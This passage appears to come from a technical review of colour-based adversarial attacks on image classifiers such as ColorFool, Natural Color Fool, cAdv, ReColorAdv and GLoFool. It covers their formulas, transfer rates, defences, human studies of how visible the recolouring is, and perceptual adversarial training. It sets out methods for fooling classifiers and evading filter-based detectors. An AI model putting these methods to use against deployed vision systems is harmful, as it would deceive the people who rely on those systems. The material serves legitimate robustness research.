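In Lab, the example grass is about (53, −32, 37). Halfway through the trials, a draw of s_a = 8 and s_b = 30 shifts its colour coordinates by 4 and 15, which changes its RGB values to (105, 138, 24), a yellower green. The jacket stays the same if the segmentation network labels it as part of the woman. The path is not sensitive, so a draw of −60 and 80 could turn the path's grey of (140, 140, 140) into (109, 152, 66), which is about as green as the original grass.

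In the published formula, all the non-sensitive regions, such as a wall, a car and a path, get the same colour shift. Each trial depends on at most eight random numbers: two each for vegetation, sky, water and everything else.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, ColorFool fooled ResNet-50 91.7% of the time. The images transferred to ResNet-18 at 34.8% and to AlexNet at 59.2%. Without the rules for sensitive regions, the rates were 94.8%, 36.2% and 60.8%, so protecting people and scenery lowered the attack's success only slightly. Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts transferred better, at 54.0% and 76.9%, but they change the colours of everything in the picture. Transfer also depended heavily on the classifier attacked, since images made against the weaker AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 only 11.4% of the time.

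Shamsabadi and colleagues tested three filters as defences: reducing the number of colour levels, median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood) and JPEG compression. For every dataset and classifier, more than 60% of ColorFool's images still fooled the classifier after the most effective filter. They also used the filters to detect attacks, flagging any image whose classification changed too much after filtering. On a set of private scenes, these detectors missed 75% of the ColorFool images made to fool ResNet-50, but only 5% of those from an iterative ℓ∞ attack.

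ColorFool's test of adversarial training was stronger than cAdv's because it attacked the defended classifier directly. The classifier was a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ noise with an additional loss that groups images of the same class together. ColorFool succeeded on 99.9% of images and the ℓ∞ attack on 50.0%. But ColorFool has no limit on distance, and by the last trials it can give most of the picture any colour, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would perform under moderate recolouring.

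### Natural Color Fool: colours from other photographs

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Natural Color Fool* that such rules depend too much on intuition and leave attacks too little freedom, so they took plausible colours from real photographs instead. Their library holds 20 colour distributions for each of the 150 classes in ADE20K, so grass, for instance, might be lush, dry or in shade.

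For the example photograph, their attack, NCF for short, segments the picture and draws one distribution from the library for each class in it. It mixes these in proportion to area, so if grass fills 70% of the picture, the grass colours make up 70% of the mixture. Finally it recolours the photograph to match the mixture's average and spread:

$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^\top = \Sigma_H$$

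Here x is a pixel's Lab colour, μ_x and μ_H are the average colours of the photograph and the mixture, and the matrices Σ_x and Σ_H describe how widely the colours vary around those averages. T is a 3 × 3 matrix, but if colour had only one coordinate, it would be the mixture's standard deviation divided by the photograph's. Suppose the photograph's b values have an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 15, and the mixture's have 35 and 12. Then T is 0.8, and a pixel's new b value is 35 + 0.8(b − 25). The grass and the jacket both go from 37 to about 45, and the grey path goes from 0 to 15, which turns it faintly yellow.

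T and μ_H are the same for every pixel, so this is a functional attack with twelve parameters. The regions affect only the choice of target colours. The formula cannot reliably give each class its chosen colours, although Yuan and colleagues describe the result as approximately doing so. If the library supplies straw-coloured grass and red clothes, the woman's jacket still turns the same colour as the grass.

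The remaining steps look for a colour mixture that transfers well. The attacker needs full access to a substitute classifier but none to the target. NCF draws 50 mixtures and keeps the one that raises the substitute's loss the most. It then adjusts T over 15 gradient steps, changing no entry by more than 0.2. It repeats the whole process ten times and returns the best image.

The table shows how much each stage adds in tests on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. It gives the percentage of images that each target classifier mislabelled when the attacker used Inception-v3 as the substitute. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and compares them.

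| Images | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Random colours from the library | 30.9 | 24.2 | 11.6 |
| Best of 50 mixtures | 42.2 | 33.0 | 14.8 |
| With ten repeats | 47.2 | 39.1 | 18.1 |
| With gradient steps as well | 57.7 | 47.7 | 23.8 |

Random colours, chosen without using a classifier, account for about two-fifths of the extra errors NCF causes on VGG19 and ResNet-50, although Yuan and colleagues call them ineffective. Part of NCF's success therefore comes from classifiers being generally less accurate on unusual colours.

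### JPEG compression and greyscale conversion

Yuan and colleagues compared NCF with five earlier colour attacks, including cAdv and ColorFool, at their default settings. All the attacks used Inception-v3 as the substitute model. The next table gives error rates for VGG19 and for an adversarially trained ResNeXt (a relative of ResNet) that has layers to remove noise from its internal activations.

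| Images | VGG19 | VGG19 + JPEG | VGG19 + greyscale | Adversarially trained ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 11.4 | 17.4 | 26.7 | 19.8 |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 45.8 | 52.7 | 33.6 | 50.1 |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 24.3 |
| ACE | 24.1 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 29.3 |
| cAdv | 23.4 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 33.1 |
| ColorFool | 31.8 | 42.1 | 31.1 | 46.3 |
| NCF | 57.7 | 62.6 | 37.9 | 60.1 |

JPEG compression had little effect on the strength of NCF. The attack's success rate rose from 57.7% to 62.6% after compression, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the defence helps the attacker. But the error rate on clean images also rose, from 11.4% to 17.4%, so NCF caused 46 additional errors per 100 images without compression and 45 with it.

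Greyscale conversion had a much larger effect. It cut cAdv's additional errors from 12.0 per 100 images to 1.1, and ColorFool's from 20.4 to 4.4, but ReColorAdv's hardly changed, from 8.5 to 7.7. These results fit how each attack treats lightness. ColorFool and cAdv leave Lab lightness unchanged, while ReColorAdv changes it, which is also why greyscale conversion failed in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests. The protection is incomplete because Lab lightness and the usual greyscale formula do not agree exactly. In the ColorFool example, the grass's greyscale value changes only from 116 to 115, but the path's changes from 140 to 129.

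The defence has a serious drawback here, since the greyscale VGG19 mislabels more than a quarter of clean images. Training the classifier on greyscale images might reduce these errors. The attacker also did not target the greyscale classifier directly, although an attack that keeps lightness fixed could change little in a greyscale image.

Adversarial training protected the ResNeXt much better against ReColorAdv than against the attacks with larger colour changes. Compared with clean images, its error rate was 4.5 percentage points higher under ReColorAdv, 26.5 under ColorFool and 40.3 under NCF. Other defences did better against NCF. A denoising network called HGD, combined with its own classifier, mislabelled 23.5% of NCF's images and 2.0% of clean ones. However, the defences are hard to rank because their classifiers differ.

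### Transfer to transformers and newer convolutional networks

Recolouring also fools vision transformers, although error rates vary widely. Yuan and colleagues made adversarial images to fool ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and tested them on three transformers. The table gives the error rates in percent, with ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | XCiT-N12 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
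| Clean | 7.5 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 5.8 |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 37.0 | 44.5 | 37.4 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 38.1 | 21.4 | 36.7 | 17.3 |
| cAdv | 41.2 | 34.4 | 44.9 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 22.9 | 35.5 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| NCF | 66.7 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 32.8 |

DeiT-S resisted every attack better than ViT-S did, though both are transformers of similar design. A network's training may therefore matter as much as its architecture. NCF's lead was also smallest on DeiT-S, and it disappeared when the substitute was a transformer too. With ViT-S as the substitute, cAdv fooled DeiT-S 32.8% of the time, while NCF fooled it 25.9% of the time.

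Agarla and Cavallaro (2024), in *GLoFool*, extended the tests to larger models with a new attack. Like ColorFool, it needs only the classifier's label. Each trial begins by applying six ordinary photo filters in random order: contrast, saturation, a tone curve, sharpening, vibrance and sepia. A program called Segment Anything then divides the picture into about 50 regions, and GLoFool adds a separate random shift to each region's a and b values. The permitted shift grows over as many as 1,500 trials. A version designed for transfer, GLoFool-T, continues until it finds three successful images and returns the third.

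This attack departs furthest from the single-function rule. The jacket, the grass and the path would all change colour independently, and so might two parts of the grass. It has no rule about which objects may change, so the woman's face could turn green if the search ran long enough.

The next table compares the attacks on ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, and DeiT-B, a bigger version of DeiT-S. Agarla and Cavallaro define the success rate as the percentage of images whose predicted label changes.

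| Attack | Made on ResNet-18, tested on ConvNeXt-L | Made on ResNet-18, tested on DeiT-B | Made and tested on ConvNeXt-L | Made on ConvNeXt-L, tested on ResNet-18 | Made on ConvNeXt-L, tested on DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 3.3 | 6.8 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 25.9 |
| NCF | 18.3 | 32.7 | 56.8 | 58.3 | 36.4 |
| GLoFool-T | 7.7 | 14.9 | 90.6 | 65.7 | 48.3 |

Images made against the small, older ResNet-18 rarely fooled ConvNeXt-L. When GLoFool-T could repeatedly query ConvNeXt-L for its predicted label, it fooled that network on nine images in ten, after an average of 457 trials, and many of those images also fooled the other networks. The low transfer rates in the first two columns therefore do not mean that newer classifiers are insensitive to colour, but an attacker has to search against a strong model to fool them.

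Larger changes alone do not explain NCF's lead among attacks on ResNet-18. Its images differed from the originals by an average of 34.8 units in Lab, slightly less than ACE's 38.2, but transferred to DeiT-B 32.7% of the time, compared with 13.0% for ACE.

Agarla and Cavallaro also tested GLoFool's filters and region shifts separately, and concluded that the filters help transfer while the region shifts help fool the classifier under attack. Their ResNet-18 results support this, with filters alone transferring to Inception-v3 27.6% of the time and region shifts alone 18.2%. On ConvNeXt-L the order was reversed, with 27.1% for filters and 36.2% for region shifts. Region shifts may therefore be more useful against stronger classifiers, though using both worked better than either alone.

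The ranking against defences also depended on which model the images were made to attack. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt mislabelled 53.6% of NCF images and 37.4% of GLoFool-T images made against ResNet-18, compared with 59.8% and 70.3% of those made against ConvNeXt-L. The published defence results contain at least one error, because the seven figures for a second version of GLoFool, designed for image quality, are identical for ResNet-18 and Inception-v3.

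### Diffusion attacks, captions and robots

More recent attacks often change more than colour. *NatADiff* (2025) describes an attack built on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The attack transferred far better than NCF across convolutional networks and transformers. According to the paper, NCF had lower rates because it can change only the colours of an existing picture. A diffusion attack can also alter shapes, textures and backgrounds. *IDATA* (2026) also uses a diffusion model to make unrestricted images that transfer. Recolouring alone is becoming a weaker option for attackers who do not need to keep the original picture.

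Tests on models that combine images with language began with cAdv. Bhattad and colleagues used it to change one word in the captions a network wrote for photographs, for example replacing the second word with "dog". They presented this as a proof of concept, and the network was much simpler than current vision-language models.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies spotlight attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its defence varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness widely during training but keeps hue fixed, because the robot has to pick up objects of a particular colour. Under attack, a model trained this way completed 88.8% of its tasks, compared with 45.0% for a model trained on a narrower range of brightness and saturation. Training on random hues made Hosseini and Poovendran's classifier more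 robust, but it would be a poor defence for a robot that relies on colour.

### Do classifiers rely on the usual colours of things?

When Bhattad and colleagues let cAdv change the colourisation network's weights and gave it no hints, the results looked unnatural, but their colours often suited the attack's target label. When the target was "golf cart", a green tint, as if from a golf course, spread over the whole picture. When the target was "tench", a kind of fish, the grey road under a car turned blue. The researchers suggested that classifiers associate certain colours with certain classes, and that cAdv exploits this.

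The pictures fit the idea, but they are selected examples, and the pattern was weaker when cAdv changed only the hints and the mask. Bhattad and colleagues' explanation for the tench also needs care, because they had the sea in mind and tench live in fresh water.

*The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports a more direct test. Maples often appear in photographs with red or yellow autumn leaves and oaks with green ones, so the paper recolours only the leaves, by hand. Of five oaks that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, two became "maple" when given autumn colours, and the probability of "maple" rose for the other three. Recolouring also switched two maples to "oak". The sample is tiny, but the colours were not chosen by a search against the classifier, so the changes must come from the leaf colour itself.

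Larger experiments show that how much networks rely on colour varies with the task. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found that converting ImageNet photographs to greyscale raised an older network's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used only 16 broad categories, and the loss of accuracy was smaller, averaging 4.8% for three networks and 1.9% for people. Colour probably matters less for telling a dog from a car than for telling one bird species from another.

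Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on greyscale copies and on copies with the red, green and blue channels switched, which can turn a strawberry blue. Accuracy fell in greyscale and fell further with switched channels. The drop in accuracy varied more between datasets than between network designs, and it was smaller for networks that had first trained on ImageNet or had seen random colour changes during training.

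Other cues usually matter more than colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one cue at a time and found that classifiers of everyday photographs relied mainly on local shape. Shuffling small patches of the image left a standard ResNet-50 with only 28% of its original accuracy. Medical imaging models depended more on colour.

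A classifier trained to rely on shape can still depend on colour, however. *The Shape of Events* (2026) rotated the hues of whole images and measured the effect on nine models. A model trained to favour shape lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary one, and the adversarially trained model lost the most. The paper suggests that training against pixel noise reduces a network's use of fine texture and may make it rely more on colour. This could help explain why Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network did so badly under Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts.

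Newer models also link objects with their usual colours. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) shows that a simple classifier can predict an object's typical colour from the internal features of CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image encoders. The predicted colour tends to match the object that the features indicate, even when that object is wrong. This shows that the features contain information about typical colours, but not that the models use it to name objects. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found signs that models do use such information. In pictures of two objects, they often confused one object's colour with the typical colour of the other. The confusion mostly disappeared when the fruit in the pictures had unnatural colours.

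Bhattad and colleagues offered a second explanation for cAdv, which does not depend on class-typical colours. In natural photographs, a change of colour usually comes with a change of brightness. Because cAdv keeps lightness fixed, it can create patches with edges marked only by a change of colour, and such edges may be absent from a classifier's training data. Singh and colleagues' results fit both explanations, since switching the channels gives objects the wrong colours and also moves the images further from the training data than greyscale conversion does.

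The two explanations probably apply to different results. Learned associations explain the green golf courses and the recoloured maples well, because the new label matches the new colour. General unfamiliarity is the more likely reason that NCF's random colours caused so many errors, since nobody chose those colours to suit a particular wrong label.

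## Whether people notice the recolouring

Laidlaw and Feizi designed ReColorAdv to produce images that viewers could not distinguish from the originals, but their evidence was LPIPS distances and selected pictures. People who were later shown both versions noticed ReColorAdv's changes about four times in ten at its usual cap. In studies of hue shifts, cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF), viewers answered different questions, and the results depend heavily on the question.

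### ReColorAdv beside the original

Laidlaw and colleagues ran this test in the paper that uses LPIPS to train classifiers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared pairs of images. Following the procedure of Zhang, Isola and colleagues, they saw each image for one second and then answered "same" or "different". In most pairs, one image was an ImageNet-100 photograph and the other was an attacked version of it.

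Some pairs showed the same image twice, and workers called 4.1% of these "different". This false-alarm rate allows a rough correction. If t is the share of pairs in which people really noticed a change, and they raised false alarms at the same rate on the rest, the share they called "different" is

$$p = t + 0.041\,(1 - t)$$

An observed 42% then corresponds to about 40% really noticed, and an observed 14% to about 10%.

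The study covered seven attacks at three bounds each. The table shows five of them, including one that alters the numbers a JPEG file stores, and omits the two that search within an LPIPS limit. "Noticed" is the percentage of pairs that workers called different, without the correction. "Fooled" is the attack's percentage success rate against a classifier trained on that attack.

| Attack | Small bound: noticed | Fooled | Medium bound: noticed | Fooled | Large bound: noticed | Fooled |
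|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise (2, 4, 8 out of 255) | 7 | 30.4 | 11 | 44.3 | 39 | 55.7 |
| ℓ2 noise | 8 | 40.6 | 12 | 59.0 | 51 | 88.5 |
| JPEG | 6 | 19.5 | 16 | 25.2 | 51 | 44.0 |
| StAdv | 8 | 28.1 | 17 | 34.7 | 37 | 55.4 |
| ReColorAdv (0.03, 0.06, 0.12) | 14 | 14.8 | 42 | 30.8 | 75 | 71.1 |

ReColorAdv's medium bound, 0.06, is the one Laidlaw and Feizi used for the CIELUV version. At this bound, the attack clearly fails to meet the indistinguishability standard. Halving the bound brings it much closer, but the attack then fools the defended classifier on only 14.8% of images.

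Laidlaw and colleagues describe bounds with the same size label as similarly visible across attacks. ReColorAdv is an exception, since workers noticed changes at its medium bound far more often than at the medium bounds of the other attacks in the table. Its medium bound is closer in visibility to the usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, at which workers noticed changes 39% of the time and the attack fooled its classifier much more often than ReColorAdv did. One NeurIPS reviewer had thought that ReColorAdv's less noticeable changes might make up for its weakness, but these figures give that idea little support.

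The comparison has some weaknesses. An attack may have a low success rate because training against it works well, not because the attack is poor. The defended classifier may also have made the recolouring more visible. ReColorAdv keeps adjusting the colours until the network makes a mistake, so it probably changes them more when the network is defended.

The number of judgements is also unclear. Laidlaw and colleagues give about 1,000 for each attack and bound, but their total of 14,000 averages about 670 for each of the 21 combinations, spread over some 130 pairs. With 670 judgements, the margin of error on the 42% is between 4 and 8 points, depending on how much workers agreed about the same pair. That makes the comparison with ℓ∞ noise at 8/255 uncertain, but not the one with the other medium bounds.

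### LPIPS and the same-or-different answers

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same answers to check LPIPS. For each attack and bound, they compared the average LPIPS distance between the paired images with the share of pairs workers called different. With activations from AlexNet, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean the points lay on a straight line. Activations from a ResNet-50 gave a correlation almost as high. Even with random, untrained network weights, LPIPS matched the workers' answers better than ℓ2 distance did.

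This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare the visibility of whole attacks. It is weaker evidence for individual photographs, because each point averages over many pairs, which largely cancels out the differences between pictures.

### Choosing the realistic version

Bhattad and colleagues tested how realistic people found images made by cAdv, the attack that steers a colourisation network. Mechanical Turk workers saw an original photograph and its attacked version for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. The study used 200 adversarial images per attack and 598 workers. Each attack's score is the share of times workers chose its image, so 0.5 means they could not tell which picture was fake.

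| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Iterative ℓ∞ noise | 0.506 |
| StAdv | 0.470 |
| cAdv, hints in 1 cluster | 0.427 |
| cAdv, hints in 2 clusters | 0.437 |
| cAdv, hints in 4 clusters | 0.473 |
| cAdv, hints in 8 clusters | 0.476 |

A simple model gives an estimate of how often viewers recognised the fake. If they recognise it in a share d of trials and guess in the rest, they choose it as the real image in (1 − d)/2 of all trials, so d is 1 minus twice the score. This makes d about 5% for the four-cluster version, which the researchers recommended, and about 15% for the one-cluster version. Bhattad and colleagues give 0.476 as cAdv's average score, but that is the score of its best version, and the mean of the four versions is 0.453.

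A viewer can notice a change without knowing which picture is the original. If a jacket is red in one photograph and blue in the other, the difference is obvious, but both colours are plausible. The cAdv scores therefore cannot be compared directly with ReColorAdv's 42%, and they do not show that cAdv's changes are hard to see. The workers also had only three seconds, and the attack only had to fool an undefended ResNet-50, which is easy.

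Bhattad and colleagues dismissed hue-shifted images as easy for people to distinguish, but did not include them in the study.

### Rating one picture at a time

In ordinary use, viewers don't have the original for comparison, so they can only judge whether the picture looks edited. Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER to measure this. In their main experiments, 346 participants recruited through the website Prolific rated images from three colour attacks and three diffusion-based attacks. Each participant rated images made by one attack.

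Participants first had to read five colour-blindness test images correctly. *How Real Is Real?*, a 2024 prototype of SCOOTER, explains that colour-blind raters would probably make colour attacks look less noticeable than they are. Participants then saw six pairs of photographs and had to identify the edited one in at least five of them.

In the main task, each participant saw 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, singly and in random order, along with six images that checked their attention. They rated each picture on a five-point scale:

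| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −2 | Definitely modified |
| −1 | Probably modified |
| 0 | Unsure |
| +1 | Probably real |
| +2 | Definitely real |

*How Real Is Real?* argues for graded ratings because a yes-or-no question could give the same score to an attack that leaves no trace and one that barely convinces the average viewer.

The instructions made participants unusually alert by describing photo filters, partial recolouring and unnatural colours as signs of editing. A leaderboard also rewarded correct answers, and there was no time limit. Participants spent about six seconds on each image in the colour experiments. People who are not looking for edits would probably miss more of them.

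### The equivalence test and its margin

An ordinary significance test looks for a difference between two averages. If it finds none, the images may really look alike, or the study may have had too few raters to detect a difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. It presumes that real and attacked images differ in average rating by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points, and requires the data to rule this out. With Δ for the real average minus the attacked average, an attack passes only if the data reject both

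$$\Delta < -0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta > 0.2$$

Suppose real images average 0.92 and attacked ones 0.80, a gap of 0.12. If the standard error of the gap is 0.04, the upper limit of 0.2 for the gap is two standard errors away, and the attack passes at the usual 5% level. If a smaller study has a standard error of 0.10, the limit is less than one standard error away and the same attack fails. A researcher cannot establish imperceptibility by asking a handful of people. The actual statistical model also accounts for differences between participants and between images.

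Fazlija and colleagues set the margin by simulation. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and recorded each group's average rating of real photographs. The widest range of averages, in the hue-shift experiment, ran from 0.75 to 1.11, or about 0.18 either side of the middle. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings of real photographs vary between groups of raters, not a measured threshold at which people become suspicious. The choice hardly matters here because every attack fell far outside the margin.

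### Results for the colour attacks

All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ noise with a bound of 4/255. The table gives their success rates and average ratings.

| Attack | Success (%) | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
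| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

On average, participants rated the hue-shifted images "probably modified" and were more confident that the cAdv and NCF images had been modified. They rated the real photographs only "probably real". In the equivalence test, the p-value for the upper limit was 1.000 to three decimal places for all six attacks, so none came close to passing. Failing an equivalence test does not prove a difference, but the gaps here are large enough to leave no doubt that there is one.

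Hue shifts did better with participants than their reputation suggested. Fazlija and colleagues describe successful hue shifts as fairly subtle and greyish, whereas cAdv left distinct patches of colour and NCF often covered the whole picture in strong colour. But the comparison favours hue shifts because participants rated only successful attacks. The hue-shift search succeeded on about 420 of 2,966 photographs, presumably the easiest to attack, while NCF's ratings come from a much larger set that included harder pictures.

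Participants' ratings of real photographs also depended on which attack's images appeared alongside them. When the attacked images had AdvPP's subtle changes, participants became less sure of the real photographs too, and the average rating of real photographs fell to 0.59. Real photographs were easy to recognise next to NCF's vivid colours. The gap between the average ratings of real and attacked images is therefore a better basis for comparing attacks than the attacked images' rating alone.

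### Why automatic scores favoured NCF

Fazlija and colleagues also computed eight automatic measures of image quality and similarity. They gave the best attack on each measure five points and the worst none. NCF finished first with 31 of a possible 40 points, although participants had found its images the most obviously modified. AdvPP, which participants had rated best, finished fifth with 17.

Seven of the eight measures compare whole collections of images rather than individual pictures. They compare the features that DINOv2 extracts from the real and attacked images. One of them, the Fréchet distance, measures how much the average and spread of these features differ between the two collections. Another, recall, is the share of real images whose features are close to those of attacked images.

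Fazlija and colleagues take the mismatch with human ratings as evidence that such measures cannot replace people. Differences in the number of images per attack probably explain much of the mismatch. Each attack contributed only its successful images, so the collections ranged from about 240 images to more than 2,700. The approximate counts below are calculated from the success rates.

| Attack | Attacked images | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
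|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,735 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 696 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 |
| cAdv | 915 | 548 |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 420 | 1,329 |
| AdvPP | 240 | 1,865 |

Apart from cAdv, the Fréchet distances rise steadily as the collections shrink. Estimates of this distance tend to be too high for small samples, and a small collection also lacks many of the subjects in the full set of photographs. NCF could therefore score well simply because it fooled the classifier on nearly every picture and so had a larger collection.

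The DINOv2 features may also have favoured NCF. The network's training includes random colour changes, which encourage it to produce similar features for differently coloured versions of a picture. NCF keeps shapes and textures, so a photograph with lurid colours can still have features close to the original's.

### Metrics for single images

The eighth measure, TOPIQ, compares each attacked image with its original. It ranked hue shifts first, which is closer to the participants' view, but gave NCF and AdvPP nearly equal scores. Fazlija and colleagues then tested TOPIQ, LPIPS and 13 other such metrics against the ratings of individual images, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated.

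The highest correlation for hue shifts was 0.46, from TOPIQ. The highest for cAdv was 0.17 and for NCF 0.15, from two other metrics. LPIPS was among the 15 metrics, so its correlations were no higher than these.

The low figures are compatible with the earlier 0.94 because LPIPS measures how much an image differs from its original, which SCOOTER's participants never saw. A large but plausible change, such as a red car turned blue, can have a high LPIPS distance and still look real. The earlier test also averaged over many pairs at several attack strengths, while SCOOTER compared individual images made by the same attack.

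Noise in the ratings must also have lowered the correlations. For NCF, 61 participants each rated 50 attacked images, giving 3,050 ratings of 1,839 different images, or fewer than two per image on average. Hue-shifted images had almost nine ratings each, and the metrics correlated best with people's ratings on those. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and the best correlation was only 0.10, so noise is not the whole explanation.

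### GPT-4o as a rater

Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and text, similar instructions and the same five-point scale. They sent it one image per request.

| Images | People, average | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, correct side of zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.59 to 1.03 | 1.81 | 95.8 |
| Hue and saturation shifts | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2 |
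| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4 |

GPT-4o ranked the three colour attacks in the same order as people did. Its ratings also separated attacked from real images more sharply than people's did, mainly because its ratings of real photographs were much more confident. It did badly on AdvPP, giving a negative rating to fewer than a third of the images.

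Rating a full set of 2,966 images with GPT-4o would have cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a study with people. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a first screen. On these results, it suits that role better for recolouring than for diffusion attacks. The prompt included instructions to look for recolouring and unnatural colours, so the model's accuracy does not show that it would detect them unprompted.

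### How much the defended classifier matters

Bhattad and colleagues' viewers could rarely pick out cAdv's fakes, but SCOOTER's participants were nearly certain that its images were modified. Differences in the questions and instructions account for some of this gap, but the classifier under attack probably matters too. cAdv had made an ordinary ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong label on almost every image, but with the same recommended settings it made SCOOTER's classifier give any wrong label on only 30.8%.

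SCOOTER's photographs were also hard to attack. Fazlija and colleagues selected pictures that the classifier labelled correctly with high confidence, up to three for each ImageNet class. Overturning a confident prediction usually takes larger colour changes. The researchers suggest two possible reasons why their examples look less natural than those in the original papers. The defended classifier may require more obtrusive changes, and the examples in the original papers may have been chosen because they looked good.

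The difficulty of fooling the classifier better explains heavy recolouring in cAdv and hue-shift images than in NCF images. The first two attacks stop searching once they have a suitable wrong label, so they stop sooner against a weaker classifier. NCF keeps looking for the colours that raise the loss most, even after it has fooled the classifier, so its images would probably look heavily recoloured whichever network it attacked.

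Fazlija and colleagues ran the attacked images through four ordinary networks to see whether their findings depended on one classifier. They found almost no relation between how real an image looked and how many of these networks it fooled, with rank correlations of 0.06 for hue shifts, 0.08 for cAdv and −0.03 for NCF. They conclude that how visible the changes are does not depend on the classifier attacked. But every image had been made to fool the defended network, so the test cannot show how images made against an ordinary network would look.

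SCOOTER did not include ReColorAdv. ReColorAdv's images might pass as real more often than those of the three colour attacks, because a slight tint can look like indoor lighting when the original is not shown, and the instructions warned participants that real indoor photographs may have odd colours. ReColorAdv might also fail often against a defended classifier, leaving few images to rate. The results for the other attacks cannot show whether either is true.

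### Whether people would still name the object correctly

An image can look edited without its correct label changing, but neither SCOOTER nor the studies of ReColorAdv and cAdv asked participants to name what the images showed.

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that many images that look fake are still easy to label. Its attack altered the settings of a generator, a network that creates pictures from scratch, instead of recolouring photographs. Three workers chose a label for each of 4,800 attacked images, and the majority was right for 99.2% of them. In a separate test, workers judged 71% to 74% of the attacked images to be real, compared with 75% of unattacked images from the same generator.

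Recolouring probably preserves labels well too, since it leaves most outlines and textures in place. NCF's low ratings therefore do not rule it out as an attack where nobody inspects the images or visible editing is acceptable. The label is most likely to change where colour helps to define the class. An orange recoloured yellow might pass for a lemon, and a classifier that labelled it a lemon would then agree with a person's label.

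## Perceptual adversarial training

On average, LPIPS distances agree well with how often people notice each kind of attack, so Laidlaw and colleagues built a defence on LPIPS. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on adversarial images found within a set LPIPS distance of each training image. Slight recolourings should fall within that distance, along with slight noise and warping, so the classifier might resist ReColorAdv without being trained on it.

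On CIFAR-10, one version of perceptual adversarial training (PAT) kept 71.0% accuracy under ReColorAdv, compared with 65.0% for a classifier trained on ReColorAdv itself. On the larger photographs of ImageNet-100, PAT was far less accurate under the attack than such a classifier.

### An LPIPS bound in place of a pixel bound

PAT keeps the usual objective of adversarial training but replaces the pixel bound with a bound on the LPIPS distance d:

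$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde{x},\,x)\,\le\,\epsilon} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)\Big]$$

Laidlaw and colleagues chose LPIPS because it puts different attacks on a similar scale. They made adversarial images with five attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv) and measured how far each image was from its original. The pixel distances varied enormously between attacks, while the LPIPS distances were similar. A pixel bound wide enough for all five would also admit very heavy noise, and a classifier trained on such noise would perform poorly.

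PAT never runs ReColorAdv during training, so ReColorAdv counts as an unseen attack. But PAT's training search may still produce very similar images. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the LPIPS threat model contains a large part of the threat models used to test PAT. Good results against ReColorAdv may therefore reflect the breadth of the perturbations used in training rather than robustness to changes beyond them.

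### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

Under an ℓ∞ bound, an attacker can easily bring a pixel value back to the nearest allowed one. An LPIPS bound has no such simple rule, because a neural network calculates the distance. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, or LPA, therefore uses a penalty during the search. It looks for the image x̃ that maximises

$$M(\tilde{x}) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(\tilde{x}, x) - \epsilon\big), \qquad M(\tilde{x}) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i(\tilde{x}) - z_y(\tilde{x})$$

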